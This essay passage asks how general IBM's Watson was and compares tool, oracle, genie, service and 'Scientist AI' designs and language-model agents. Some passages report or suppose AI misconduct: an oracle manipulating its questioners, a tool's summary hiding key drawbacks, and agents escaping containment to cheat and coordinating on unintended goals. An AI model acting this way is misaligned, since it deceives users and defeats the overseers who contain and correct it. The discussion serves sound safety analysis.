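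Watson therefore did learn from experience, but it mainly learned how much to rely on each scorer. People wrote the scorers, often to fix a particular kind of mistake. In *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, Welty gives examples from his time on the team. One clue asked for the Frenchman known as the father of bacteriology. Instead of Louis Pasteur, Watson answered "How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman", a film title. One score was far higher than any in the training data and outweighed the rest, so the engineers capped scores. Another clue asked for the first foreigner to address a joint session of Congress, in 1824. Watson ranked President Bush above Lafayette until the team added a scorer for dates. Watson also answered "kosher" to a clue about what grasshoppers mainly eat, so the team added a scorer that took account of grammar.

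### The hardware

For the match, Watson ran on 90 IBM Power 750 servers with a total of 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory. The servers ran Linux and, with their disks and networking equipment, filled ten racks. Welty notes that the Power 750 was an ordinary commercial product, on sale since February 2010. According to IBM, the text and databases that Watson searched came to less than one terabyte. Watson kept several copies of parts of this material in memory so that different groups of servers could work on it at once.

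Watson was a cluster of servers, not a mainframe in IBM's sense. IBM's mainframes are a separate line of large machines for work such as processing bank transactions. It is also unclear whether Watson was a supercomputer. SmartData Collective's *Turns out IBM's Watson not supercomputer* suggests that it was too slow to qualify by 2011 standards, but also that IBM may have had marketing reasons for avoiding the word.

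The cluster made Watson fast enough to play. One processor core needed about two hours to answer a question. Dividing that work evenly among 2,880 cores would reduce the time to about 2.5 seconds, close to the roughly two seconds Welty reports. The extra hardware did not by itself give Watson any new kind of ability.

The popular picture of one big shared computer describes how a machine is used. It barely fits the quiz machine, which answered one clue at a time for one television programme, but it fits the later business better. In *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, Kelly contrasts the single computer "tucked away in a room at IBM Research" with the Watson that customers could reach through the cloud.

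### How well it played

The team measured the share of clues Watson attempted and its precision, the share of those attempts that were correct. A cautious player attempts fewer clues but gets a larger share of them right. By 2010, Watson reached about 85% precision when it attempted 70% of the clues. Out of 100 clues, it would answer about 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and leave 30 unanswered.

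Watson was a large improvement on earlier systems. Before the project began, four people at IBM had spent six years on PIQUANT, a question-answering program that was among the best of its time. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, PIQUANT answered 13% of the clues correctly. Even on the 5% of clues it was most confident about, it was right only 47% of the time.

Winning human players typically answered between 40% and 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues on average and got 92% of those right. The comparison with Watson's test results is imperfect because the human players had to beat two opponents to the buzzer before they could answer, and Watson did not have to do this in its tests. By the time the team published its paper, Watson had won 64% of its practice games against former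 contestants.

Watson then faced Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, in a special match. Ferrucci, writing in a NASA magazine, dates the victory to 14 January 2011, about a month before the match aired on television. He recalls a few ludicrous answers and many "astonishingly correct ones". The result made headlines, but the team had already warned that one or two games would be too few to measure how well Watson answered questions in a statistically meaningful way. Large bets can decide a game. The tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of Watson's ability.

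The match also differed from a normal game. Watson could not see or hear, so, according to IBM, it received each clue as a text file at the moment the human players saw it. IBM and the producers excluded questions that depended on pictures, sound or video, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber that contestants had to name. They also excluded questions that needed a spoken explanation from the host. In one such category, contestants must name the two states whose postal abbreviations form a word, so the correct response to "Vain" is Virginia and Indiana.

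Leaving out pictures only limited the kinds of input Watson had to handle. The questions with spoken instructions are more relevant to generality, because each such category is a small new task that a person can learn from a sentence or two and perform immediately. Watson could handle some unusual categories, such as those requiring rhyming answers, but these appeared often enough for programmers to prepare for them. Puzzles of all kinds made up only 2% to 3% of clues.

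### The transfer to another test

In 2008, researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether DeepQA could do anything besides play *Jeopardy!* by trying it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran a standard test of question answering. TREC questions had a simpler form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Systems had to justify their answers from a collection of about a million documents, had a week to answer 500 questions, and did not have to judge their own confidence well.

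Without any changes, DeepQA answered about 35% of the TREC questions correctly. The researchers then added parts of PIQUANT and of OpenEphyra, a Carnegie Mellon system, that identified the type of answer a TREC question required and found examples of that type in the text. They also retrained the ranking model on TREC questions so that it would learn which scorers were most useful on the new test. Choosing and connecting the new parts took a few weeks. Accuracy rose to more than 60%, whereas PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, both designed for TREC, had scored below 50%.

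When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2010, adaptation raised accuracy from 51% to 67%. The unadapted system's score had itself risen by about 16 percentage points since the earlier experiment, even though the team had spent most of the previous two years preparing for *Jeopardy!*, which has a different style of question. Some of that work was evidently useful elsewhere, unlike Deep Blue's chess program.

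The experiment is much weaker evidence that Watson was a general intelligence. Both tests require short factual answers that can be found in a collection of text. IBM had also worked on TREC for years and had suitable components ready to add. The adaptation was not broad generalisation in Chollet's sense, because the designers foresaw the situation and changed the program to suit it. Ferrucci and colleagues called the result "just one adaptation experiment" and presented it as a sign that the architecture could accept new components without performing worse on its original task.

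### From quiz questions to patients

Medicine was a harder test, and IBM was discussing it publicly as soon as the match was over. A set of slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describes three ways the team adapted Watson for medicine. The team gave it medical textbooks and journals to search, retrained the ranking model on medical questions, and added new specialised medical programs for analysing questions, proposing answers and assessing evidence.

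Many of the training questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition for physicians. One was about which gene's mutations cause an inherited bowel disease. This question is very similar to a *Jeopardy!* clue, because a textbook is likely to state the answer in a single sentence.

Patients present a different problem. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 63-year-old with a tremor at rest, an expressionless face and difficulty walking. The question is which part of the nervous system is affected. No document describes this patient. A doctor would first recognise Parkinson's disease and then recall which part of the brain it damages.

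Watson was not built to reason through such steps, so IBM's researchers designed another system, WatsonPaths, around it. WatsonPaths picks out the important facts in the description and sends Watson smaller questions about them, such as what causes a resting tremor. It connects Watson's answers in a graph, working forward from the symptoms and backward from the possible answers to the original question, then calculates which conclusion has the most support. The researchers tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam materials, excluding those that required looking at images. Guessing would have scored about 20%.

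| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

WatsonPaths improved modestly on Watson but still got more than half of the full set wrong. Lally and colleagues say they designed the method to work in any domain, and suggest its way of reasoning about causes could also help with car repairs. The reasoning method may well carry over, but the version they tested also relied on a medical dictionary, rules for deciding whether a laboratory result was high or low, and examples that medical students had marked up by hand. A version for mechanics would need its own equivalents.

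Hospital records caused further trouble. According to the NIST slides, they were full of inconsistent abbreviations, spelling mistakes and contradictory problem lists, and staff could not even search a patient's file for the word "rash". Some of the difficulty therefore came from the hospitals. But new hospital staff have to cope with the same records, and much human work involves similarly messy information.

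Watson's commercial results fell short of the advertising. *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, June 2017) found that six years of promises had produced many headlines but no clear evidence of profit or substantial new business. Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer* judged that Watson was not doing as well against cancer as it had against Jennings and Rutter. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* implies that even doctors who had hoped Watson would succeed were still waiting. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

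Watson's technical record is a better guide to how general it was than its commercial record, because a product can fail for unrelated reasons such as price, poor data or bad management. Specialists had to do more work to make the system useful at each step away from the quiz, first to TREC, then to medical trivia and then to patients.

### The case for calling Watson general

Some people who followed Watson objected to the label "narrow". They could point out that it answered questions about almost anything, that its architecture was reusable, and that the list of its uses kept growing. Each point has some truth to it.

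Watson's subject matter was open. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reports that IBM judged Watson on five measures, one of which was the ability to deal with a broad and open domain. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer required, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Programmers could not have written a separate routine for each type, so they needed methods that worked on text about any topic. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

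Watson answered clues in nearly every domain, but this was a single task, so people who look only at the domains will overestimate how general it was. A clue about ballet and a clue about Abraham Lincoln both require a player to read a sentence and produce a short answer. Watson might have answered a clue about the board game Parcheesi, but it could not have played Parcheesi, which a child can learn in a few minutes. It also could not plan how to deal with an unfamiliar problem. AlphaZero, by contrast, performs several tasks within the single domain of board games.

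The TREC experiment shows that DeepQA's methods could be applied beyond one quiz. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes how the system was adapted to a new field. Engineers ran it on questions from that field, and experts checked its answers. Researchers sorted the mistakes into classes, estimated how much eliminating each class would improve accuracy, and invented new algorithms for the classes that mattered most. They repeated the cycle until the system was accurate enough. The work required highly trained specialists in language processing and machine learning, and Ferrucci and Brown describe this research as the most expensive part of adaptation. They write that a new domain "requires inventing new technologies".

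They also expected each new domain to require less research as the stock of algorithms grew. This was reasonable, since the team preferred solutions that fixed a large class of errors and tried to avoid fixing one narrow problem at a time, which it called "mole whacking". If new domains had eventually required no research, Watson would have become a general system for answering questions, but it would still have needed other abilities to do anything else.

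People need help with new fields too, as defenders of Watson can point out. Nobody practises medicine without years of teaching, and an average adult would adapt badly to most unfamiliar professions, so it is fair to warn against setting the standard for machines too high. But Watson needed a different kind of help. A medical student can learn from the books, examples and corrections a teacher provides. IBM gave Watson books and examples as well, but it also had to write new programs to interpret them.

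Watson therefore does not meet Wang and Goertzel's definition, which depends on what a system can learn. Watson could learn from experience how much weight to give each scorer, but more experience would not have produced a new scorer for a kind of problem that the existing ones could not handle.

The growing list of uses is the weakest of the three points, although it is the one customers were most likely to notice. According to Kelly, Watson began as one application with five core technologies and grew into 28 separate services, including programs that recognised images, inferred people's personalities and weighed trade-offs. The quiz-playing program did not learn to recognise images, and improving the image program would not have made it better at answering clues. By this stage, "Watson" resembled the imaginary bundle of a thousand narrow programs, and adding more programs would not have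 made it better at learning.

Watson was nevertheless much less narrow than Deep Blue. It dealt with ordinary language, which earlier programs had handled badly. It could also be a useful part of a broader system in which other programs consulted it for language and memory, and WatsonPaths used it this way.

### How other people have classified it

Most published classifications treat Watson as narrow AI, but for different reasons. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) lists it, along with Siri and Alexa, as "Competent Narrow AI", where "competent" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult.

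"Competent" seems a low rating for a machine that beat two of the best players in the history of *Jeopardy!* Deep Blue is rated two levels higher, among systems that perform at least as well as 99% of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues say their placements are approximate, and the right level depends on the task. Watson probably belongs near Deep Blue if it is rated on *Jeopardy!* clues alone, but "competent" may even be generous if it is rated on everything people might want to ask, including the medical cases. A different level would not change the label "narrow", because the scheme rates breadth separately.

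Wang sorts AI projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce, and he puts Watson under capability, together with the Go program AlphaGo. Projects of this type aim to solve a practical problem that only humans can currently solve. He sees their weakness as the lack of generality and flexibility in special-purpose solutions. He also leaves Watson out of his list of representative AGI projects because it is not "clearly oriented to AGI". This criterion concerns the builders' aim rather than the system's breadth. A system could fail it and still be general by accident, as some people believe happened with programs that predict the next word. Watson does not qualify as AGI by either its builders' aim or its abilities.

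IBM has its own scheme, with a stage called "broad AI" between narrow and general. Gil (2017), in *AI Frontiers*, a presentation by an IBM Research vice president, defines the stages as follows:

- Narrow AI handles a single task in a single domain, sometimes with superhuman speed and accuracy.
- Broad AI handles several tasks in several domains, works with more than one kind of data and can explain its results.
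- General AI learns and reasons across domains and has broad autonomy. The presentation dates it to "2050 and beyond".

MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* uses the same three stages and lists *Jeopardy!*, the site of Watson's most famous achievement, as a narrow task alongside chess, Go and translation. This classification is sensible, but *Jeopardy!* meets only half of Gil's definition. It is a single task, but its questions range from ballet to Supreme Court judges, which makes it hard to describe as a single domain. The scheme also makes autonomy part of general AI, although a system could have great breadth and still act only when asked a question.

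On IBM's website, Mucci and Stryker's *Getting ready for artificial general intelligence with examples* calls Watson a supercomputer and an example of narrow AI, because it excels in its own domain but lacks general problem-solving skills. Mucci and Stryker apply "narrow" to almost all AI that existed at the time, including large language models. They use the label more broadly than the Google DeepMind paper, which lists ChatGPT as general AI at a low level of performance. Both sources classify Watson as narrow, but that agreement doesn't settle whether a chatbot that writes essays and computer code is also narrow.

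### "Cognitive computing"

While IBM's researchers were describing Watson as narrow, its executives and advertisers preferred the term "cognitive". In *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association, IBM's senior vice president John Kelly calls Watson the first "cognitive system". He defines cognitive computing as systems that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans", and adds that it involves neither sentience nor autonomy. He says customers should judge it by practical results, such as profits, new discoveries and lives saved, and that its success will not depend on a Turing test or on how well a computer mimics people.

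IBM described Watson as "cognitive", a word that comes from the study of minds, and its advertising took full advantage of that association. In one commercial, Watson told Bob Dylan that it could read 800 million pages a second and that the main themes of his songs were that "time passes" and "love fades". An IBM vice president told *Adweek* that companies could use cognitive computing to "outthink cancer", as well as risk, doubt and their competitors. That list suggests a machine that can think about anything, although IBM's description, read carefully, does not claim that Watson was general or had a human mind.

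Roger Schank, who had worked on getting computers to understand language since the 1960s, called Watson a fraud in a blog post titled *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015). He wrote that anyone who remembered the 1960s would describe Bob Dylan as a protest singer, but a program that counted words would miss this because the songs do not mention Vietnam or civil rights by name. He also imagined telling Watson that a friend was buying a lot of sleeping pills. A person would realise that the friend might be suicidal and go to help. Schank argued that reasoning requires goals, plans, past experience and some grasp of what other people believe, and that Watson had none of these.

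"Counting words" is an unfair description of how DeepQA worked. Word counts could not distinguish Nixon from Ford, and the team wrote a scorer for logical structure to solve that problem. An encyclopedia article on Dylan might also have given Watson the fact that Schank thought it would miss. His criticism of the advertisements is much stronger. Nothing in the pipeline gave Watson a reason to worry about the friend with the pills, and the phrase "outthink cancer" implied far more ability than answering 42% of the questions in a medical test.

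Schank and IBM's marketing department disagreed about whether Watson resembled a thinking person, which is a separate question from how many tasks it could do. Even if Schank was wrong and Watson understood every clue in Searle's sense, it could still only answer quiz questions. IBM later used "cognitive" for a collection of separate business services, which encouraged customers to infer from a supposed resemblance to human thought that Watson could do a wide range of tasks.

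## General systems built to answer questions and carry out requests

Many people took Watson for an early version of a central machine that would answer anyone's questions about anything. Such a machine would have no body and no activities of its own between requests, and it would not be modelled on a person. It can be called a *mainframe-style system*, after the large shared computers that people once used through terminals. The name describes its role, and the machine could run on any hardware.

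A machine that answers questions and carries out requests can be narrow or general. A railway's enquiry computer fits this description but can only answer questions about timetables. Working only in text doesn't make a machine narrow, because people can put almost any mental task into words, such as translating a contract, finding the error in a proof or planning meals for a diabetic. Watson was narrow because of its programs, not because it worked in text.

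A machine that only answers questions can explain how to run a warehouse but can't run one. Whether this disqualifies it as AGI depends on the definition. Wang and Goertzel's definition is based on what a system can learn, so a machine that never acts might qualify. In "What are AGI and superintelligence?", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre requires "full" AGI to do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously and at expert level. A machine that only answers questions would not meet that standard, however good its answers were.

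### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, in a piece reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent (a system that acts in the world to achieve goals), whereas he thought it could also be a tool.

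Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the result, including what the action would probably cause and which other actions would also score well. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Watson acted as an agent on *Jeopardy!*, but the same software could have worked as a tool by listing its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them.

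Karnofsky called the general version "tool-AGI" and thought it should be the default picture of how AGI would work, since nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He considered it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. It might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to trick the person asking.

One reader replied with a few lines of mock code in which a program works out how to bring about peace on earth and then tells the user to press Enter. The joke illustrates a real weakness in the proposal, since human approval adds little if nobody can judge the plan. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern reports a related worry from Stuart Armstrong, that a tool's summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people. These objections concern a tool's safety, and an unsafe tool could still be general.

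Bostrom drew finer distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term objectives without waiting for orders. He also discussed tools in Karnofsky's sense. He was describing forms a superintelligence might take, so he assumed great ability in every case and varied only what the machine does with it.

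Oracles and tools can look identical to a user, but people who write about oracles often picture an agent confined to answering questions. If its goal were to answer correctly, such an agent could, in Gwern's summary of Bostrom's concerns, manipulate people into asking easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable. A tool would have no such goal, but Bostrom still doubted that very capable tools would be safe, because a powerful enough search for solutions could turn up harmful plans nobody intended.

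### Comprehensive services and Scientist AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes getting generality from a growing collection of systems rather than a single machine. Each system in these "comprehensive AI services" would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones. If nobody had yet built a system for a request, these services would interpret it, ask for clarification, suggest a design, then build, test and monitor the new system.

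Drexler's proposal differs from the imaginary bundle of a thousand narrow programs mainly in its development services. The bundle can't handle an unforeseen request without a programmer's help, and Drexler's collection would be general only if those services could do the programmer's job. In 2019 he expected AI to depend on human insight for some time, both for fundamental innovations and for defining new areas in which to search for them.

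In a talk under the same title, Drexler (2018) said he avoided the term AGI because people who use it mean an AGI *agent*. His own term uses "comprehensive" in place of "general". Some services would be agents, such as self-driving cars, but the collection would not be one. His favourite example of a highly intelligent non-agent is a translation system. It would translate better if it understood history, chemistry and human motives, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another. Like Watson, such a translator would have very broad knowledge but only one task.

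A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio designed a different kind of non-agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". It takes a question with some context, X, and a possible answer, Y, and returns the probability that Y is true. One part, the world model, proposes theories about the causes of what people have observed. The other part, the inference machine, averages the predictions of those theories:

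P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over every theory T

Here D is the observed data and P(T | D) is the weight of theory T. Theories that fit the data well get more weight, and so do shorter theories, under the same rule that Legg and Hutter use to favour simple environments. No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the evidence equally well and are equally long. One gives the drug a 90% chance of damaging the liver and the other gives it a 10% chance. Scientist AI would average the two and answer 50%. A conventionally trained network might settle on either theory and report that theory's figure with too much confidence.

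Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one state of the world to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only estimates probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers gave one category double weight. The proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no freedom to act, since its theories determine one correct probability for each question. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

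Training might still produce hidden goals by accident. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) limit this risk by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with similar training error by the most that training could increase that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The team has also specified what a program for preparing the training data must do, but has not supplied a finished one. The absence of goals is therefore a feature of the design that has not yet been tested in a full-scale Scientist AI. In *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critic expects that even a successful version would run into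 the same alignment failures as agents.

A city that wanted to reduce its traffic jams would get something different from each of these systems.

| System | What it would do for the city | Goals of its own | Does its author call it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (Karnofsky) | Score many timings for the traffic lights and display the best, with their likely effects | None | Yes, "tool-AGI" |
| Oracle (Bostrom) | Answer a question about what would reduce the jams | Possibly one, such as answering correctly | He discusses it as a form of superintelligence |
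| Genie (Bostrom) | Retime the lights on command, then wait | Carrying out the command | As for the oracle |
| Sovereign (Bostrom) | Run the city's transport indefinitely | Broad and long-term | As for the oracle |
| Comprehensive AI services (Drexler) | Model traffic, design timings and predict residents' objections with separate services, leaving officials to choose | Bounded goals in some services | No, but he calls it general intelligence |
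| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Give the probability that a particular timing would shorten journeys | None, by design | They call it "non-agentic" AI |

Bengio and colleagues use "AGI" for AI with intelligence comparable to that of humans. They warn specifically about "agentic AGIs", and the word "agentic" would be redundant if every AGI had to be an agent.

### Whether wide competence requires agency

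Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools both commercially and intellectually. Commercially, he argues, people want results, and human supervision delays those results. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first improved the team's play by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, many victories came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

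The intellectual argument, which bears more directly on generality, is that a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think, what to look up and which experiment to run. For example, a clinical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Gwern adds that an agent could always choose to only give answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

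Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that a machine needs goals even to answer questions. He reasoned that it has to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague. He noted that Google Maps also picks a good answer out of a vast number of possible ones, but runs as a tool.

Gwern's comparison is persuasive as a ranking, but a tool can be second best without being narrow. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's attention mechanism, which concentrates computation on the most relevant parts of the input. By that standard even Drexler's translator takes actions, but it still has no preference about the state of the world, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by a goal. Gwern makes a good case that broad competence requires choices about what to compute and learn, but this doesn't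 show that the system must also have a goal.

Tasks that require new information or many steps are the harder cases. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend collecting more data and explain why. Scientist AI could similarly estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty, and leave people to run the best one. Bengio and colleagues would also allow separate code, open to inspection, to search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the predictor, but they rule out training the predictor on the effects of its own answers.

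Drexler replies that agents may have to make fast decisions, such as how to steer a car, but that strategy unfolds slowly, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. For these reasons, Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

These replies show that the component with broad knowledge and reasoning need not be an agent, but a long project still needs agency from some source. Somebody or something has to run the experiment, notice that it failed and try another, and a predictor combined with a program that does all this is an agent if one counts the two together. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, doing it and reporting what happened. If a definition of AGI requires the machine to finish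 long projects alone, therefore, no pure question-answerer can satisfy it.

### Language models as shared machines

Large language models came much closer to the mainframe-style picture than Watson did. A company trains one model, runs it in data centres and lets millions of people consult it on almost any subject. The same model can draft a letter or correct a computer program. A user can invent a word game, explain the rules in a sentence and start playing, which Watson could not do. In a 2026 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that the original ChatGPT of November 2022 was not at human level in most ways but was clearly "general" in a way that earlier AI had not been.

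The early chatbots also stopped after each reply and did nothing until the next request. They could sound very much like people because they had learned from human writing, but their role was like that of a reference desk.

It is harder to say whether they were tools. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals. Developers then usually give it goals by training it on examples of instructions and good responses, and by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The resulting model is partly an oracle, because it answers questions, and partly a genie, because it carries out requests such as "shorten this report".

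People who worried about genies often imagined one that took its orders too literally. In a well-known example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because adding more water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. Commenters on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum post written 11 years after Karnofsky's critique, noted that ChatGPT generally understood such requests as a person would. One of them attributed this to its training on human language. This is encouraging for everyday requests, but it is little evidence of how a system would behave if it had goals that its developers didn't intend.

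Commenters in the same discussion debated whether Karnofsky or Gwern had been right. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Language models became broad by predicting text before companies put much effort into making them act, which supports Karnofsky on one point. But GPT-3, an early language model, could play the part of an agent after learning only from stored text. Gwern takes this as a sign that predicting people's words also teaches a system to imitate their pursuit of goals.

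A simple program can turn a language model into an agent. It gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. The program then carries out that step, perhaps by running some code or opening a web page, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts it again. This cycle can continue for hours or days. Developers can also train the model specifically to succeed at this kind of work.

The machine is still central and shared, and it still has no body, but it now does more than answer questions. It may take hundreds of unreviewed steps between one human message and the next, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents, including agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Karnofsky's description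 of a program with no wants and no reason to deceive does not fit these systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the case for a predictor without goals, but even it reports that LawZero, Bengio's organisation, is now researching agentic extensions of that predictor.

Because some agents work for long periods, any measure of generality should also account for how long tasks take. Richard Ngo has proposed rating systems by how long their tasks would take a human. According to AISafety.info, a "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, such as recognising an object in a picture, while a "1-month AGI" can do things like develop a new app. A chatbot might be able to do minute-long tasks in nearly every subject but month-long tasks in only a few.

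### "General-purpose AI"

Lawmakers needed a term for these models that didn't depend on defining AGI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

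The Act distinguishes the model from the products that companies build with it. A chatbot, a legal search service and a programming assistant may all use the same model, so a fault in the model can affect all three. The Act therefore places duties on the company that supplies the model.

Under this definition, a model can be general without being as good as a person at any task. "Distinct tasks" requires breadth, and "competently" sets a minimum level of performance, but the definition doesn't tie that level to a median adult, an expert or any other human. It also has no criteria for goals, autonomy, consciousness or likeness to a mind. A model that writes, translates and summarises at a mediocre level can therefore qualify, but a superhuman chess program doesn't, because it only plays chess.

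Even the Act's stricter category, for models with "systemic risk", covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, rather than those of humans. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is practical for a regulator because a company can estimate the size of a training run much more easily than it can show how its model compares with humanity.

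Toner jokes that general-purpose artificial intelligence is "obviously a totally different thing from artificial general intelligence". The names are nearly the same, but the legal term doesn't involve the comparison with humans that usually comes with AGI. Aguirre connects the two by treating general-purpose AI as a broad class with several levels of ability. "Human-competitive" systems perform at an average human level, "expert-competitive" systems handle most tasks like an expert, and full AGI is superhuman.

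Aguirre's definition of general-purpose systems is stricter than the EU's in one respect. He requires them to adapt to tasks for which nobody specifically trained them, while the Act requires only a wide range of tasks. A model trained on a thousand separate jobs that could do nothing else might satisfy the Act's wording, but it would not count as general-purpose under Aguirre's definition.

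## Machines that copy the human brain or its ways of thinking

Unlike the EU's lawmakers, many AI researchers have taken humans as their starting point, because humans are the one example of broad intelligence that almost everyone accepts. These researchers have not agreed on what to copy.

### Five things to copy

Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes a person and a computer by the same three sequences: percepts, or what it takes in (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). He then separates five aims of AI research by what has to match between the person and the computer. Suppose five teams all want to build an artificial family doctor.

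The *structure* team simulates a doctor's brain because brains produce human intelligence. All three sequences have to match, so the same patient should cause the same internal changes and receive the same advice. The *behaviour* team wants a machine that patients can't tell from a doctor. P and A have to match, but the internal changes can differ. The *capability* team cares only about solving particular problems, such as diagnosing a rash correctly, since people often judge one another's intelligence by the problems they can solve.

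The *function* team sees intelligence as a set of abilities and builds programs for remembering, reasoning, planning and so on. The computer's rule for turning an input into an output has to resemble the human one, even if the two never face the same inputs. The *principle* team looks for one general rule for making the best decision based on all past experience. It expects the machine to become skilled at medicine once it has had enough medical experience.

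Wang's own examples, and the main difficulty he sees with each aim, are as follows:

| Aim | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of cells in the brain's cortex | Some biological details may be impossible or pointless to reproduce |
| Behaviour | The Turing test, ChatGPT | Human behaviour also depends on human biology and culture |
| Capability | Watson, AlphaGo | No agreed set of problems defines intelligence |
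| Function | Soar, a program discussed below | Separately built functions are hard to combine |
| Principle | AIXI, NARS | A single theory may not cover everything that minds do |

Wang disagrees with the common view that these efforts address parts of the same problem and will eventually converge, because their aims often require conflicting designs. For example, a faithful copy of the doctor's brain has to forget what she forgets, while the capability team would try to eliminate every such lapse.

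Wang also rejects the common belief that copying the brain is the most fundamental approach and would achieve the aims of all the others. Human behaviour depends on a body and a lifetime of experience as well as a brain. An exact copy of the doctor's brain that had no hands and spent its first year answering emails would soon behave differently from her. By Wang's own definition, complete success in the structural approach includes matching percepts and actions, so his argument shows only that a copied brain would not be enough for that success.

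The best-known alternative classification, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, divides AI by whether a system should think or act, and whether it should do so as humans do or rationally.

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Work through a problem in the steps a person would take | Draw only the conclusions that follow from the premises |
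| Acting | Behave as a person would | Choose the action with the best expected result |

The difference between the columns shows up wherever people make mistakes. If people often forget to carry a digit when adding long numbers, a program that thinks humanly should sometimes make the same mistake, while a rational one should get the sum right.

Wang's behaviour aim is the same as "acting humanly", and his principle aim belongs in the rational column. The grid has no separate boxes for his capability and function aims. It also puts a simulation of neurons and a psychologist's model of mental arithmetic in the same box, "thinking humanly", although the simulation might copy every cell and the model copies none. Wang's scheme distinguishes them better. Neither scheme measures breadth, so a system in any category could be narrow.

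### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is the most literal way to copy the brain's structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation reproduces those causes too, down to some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

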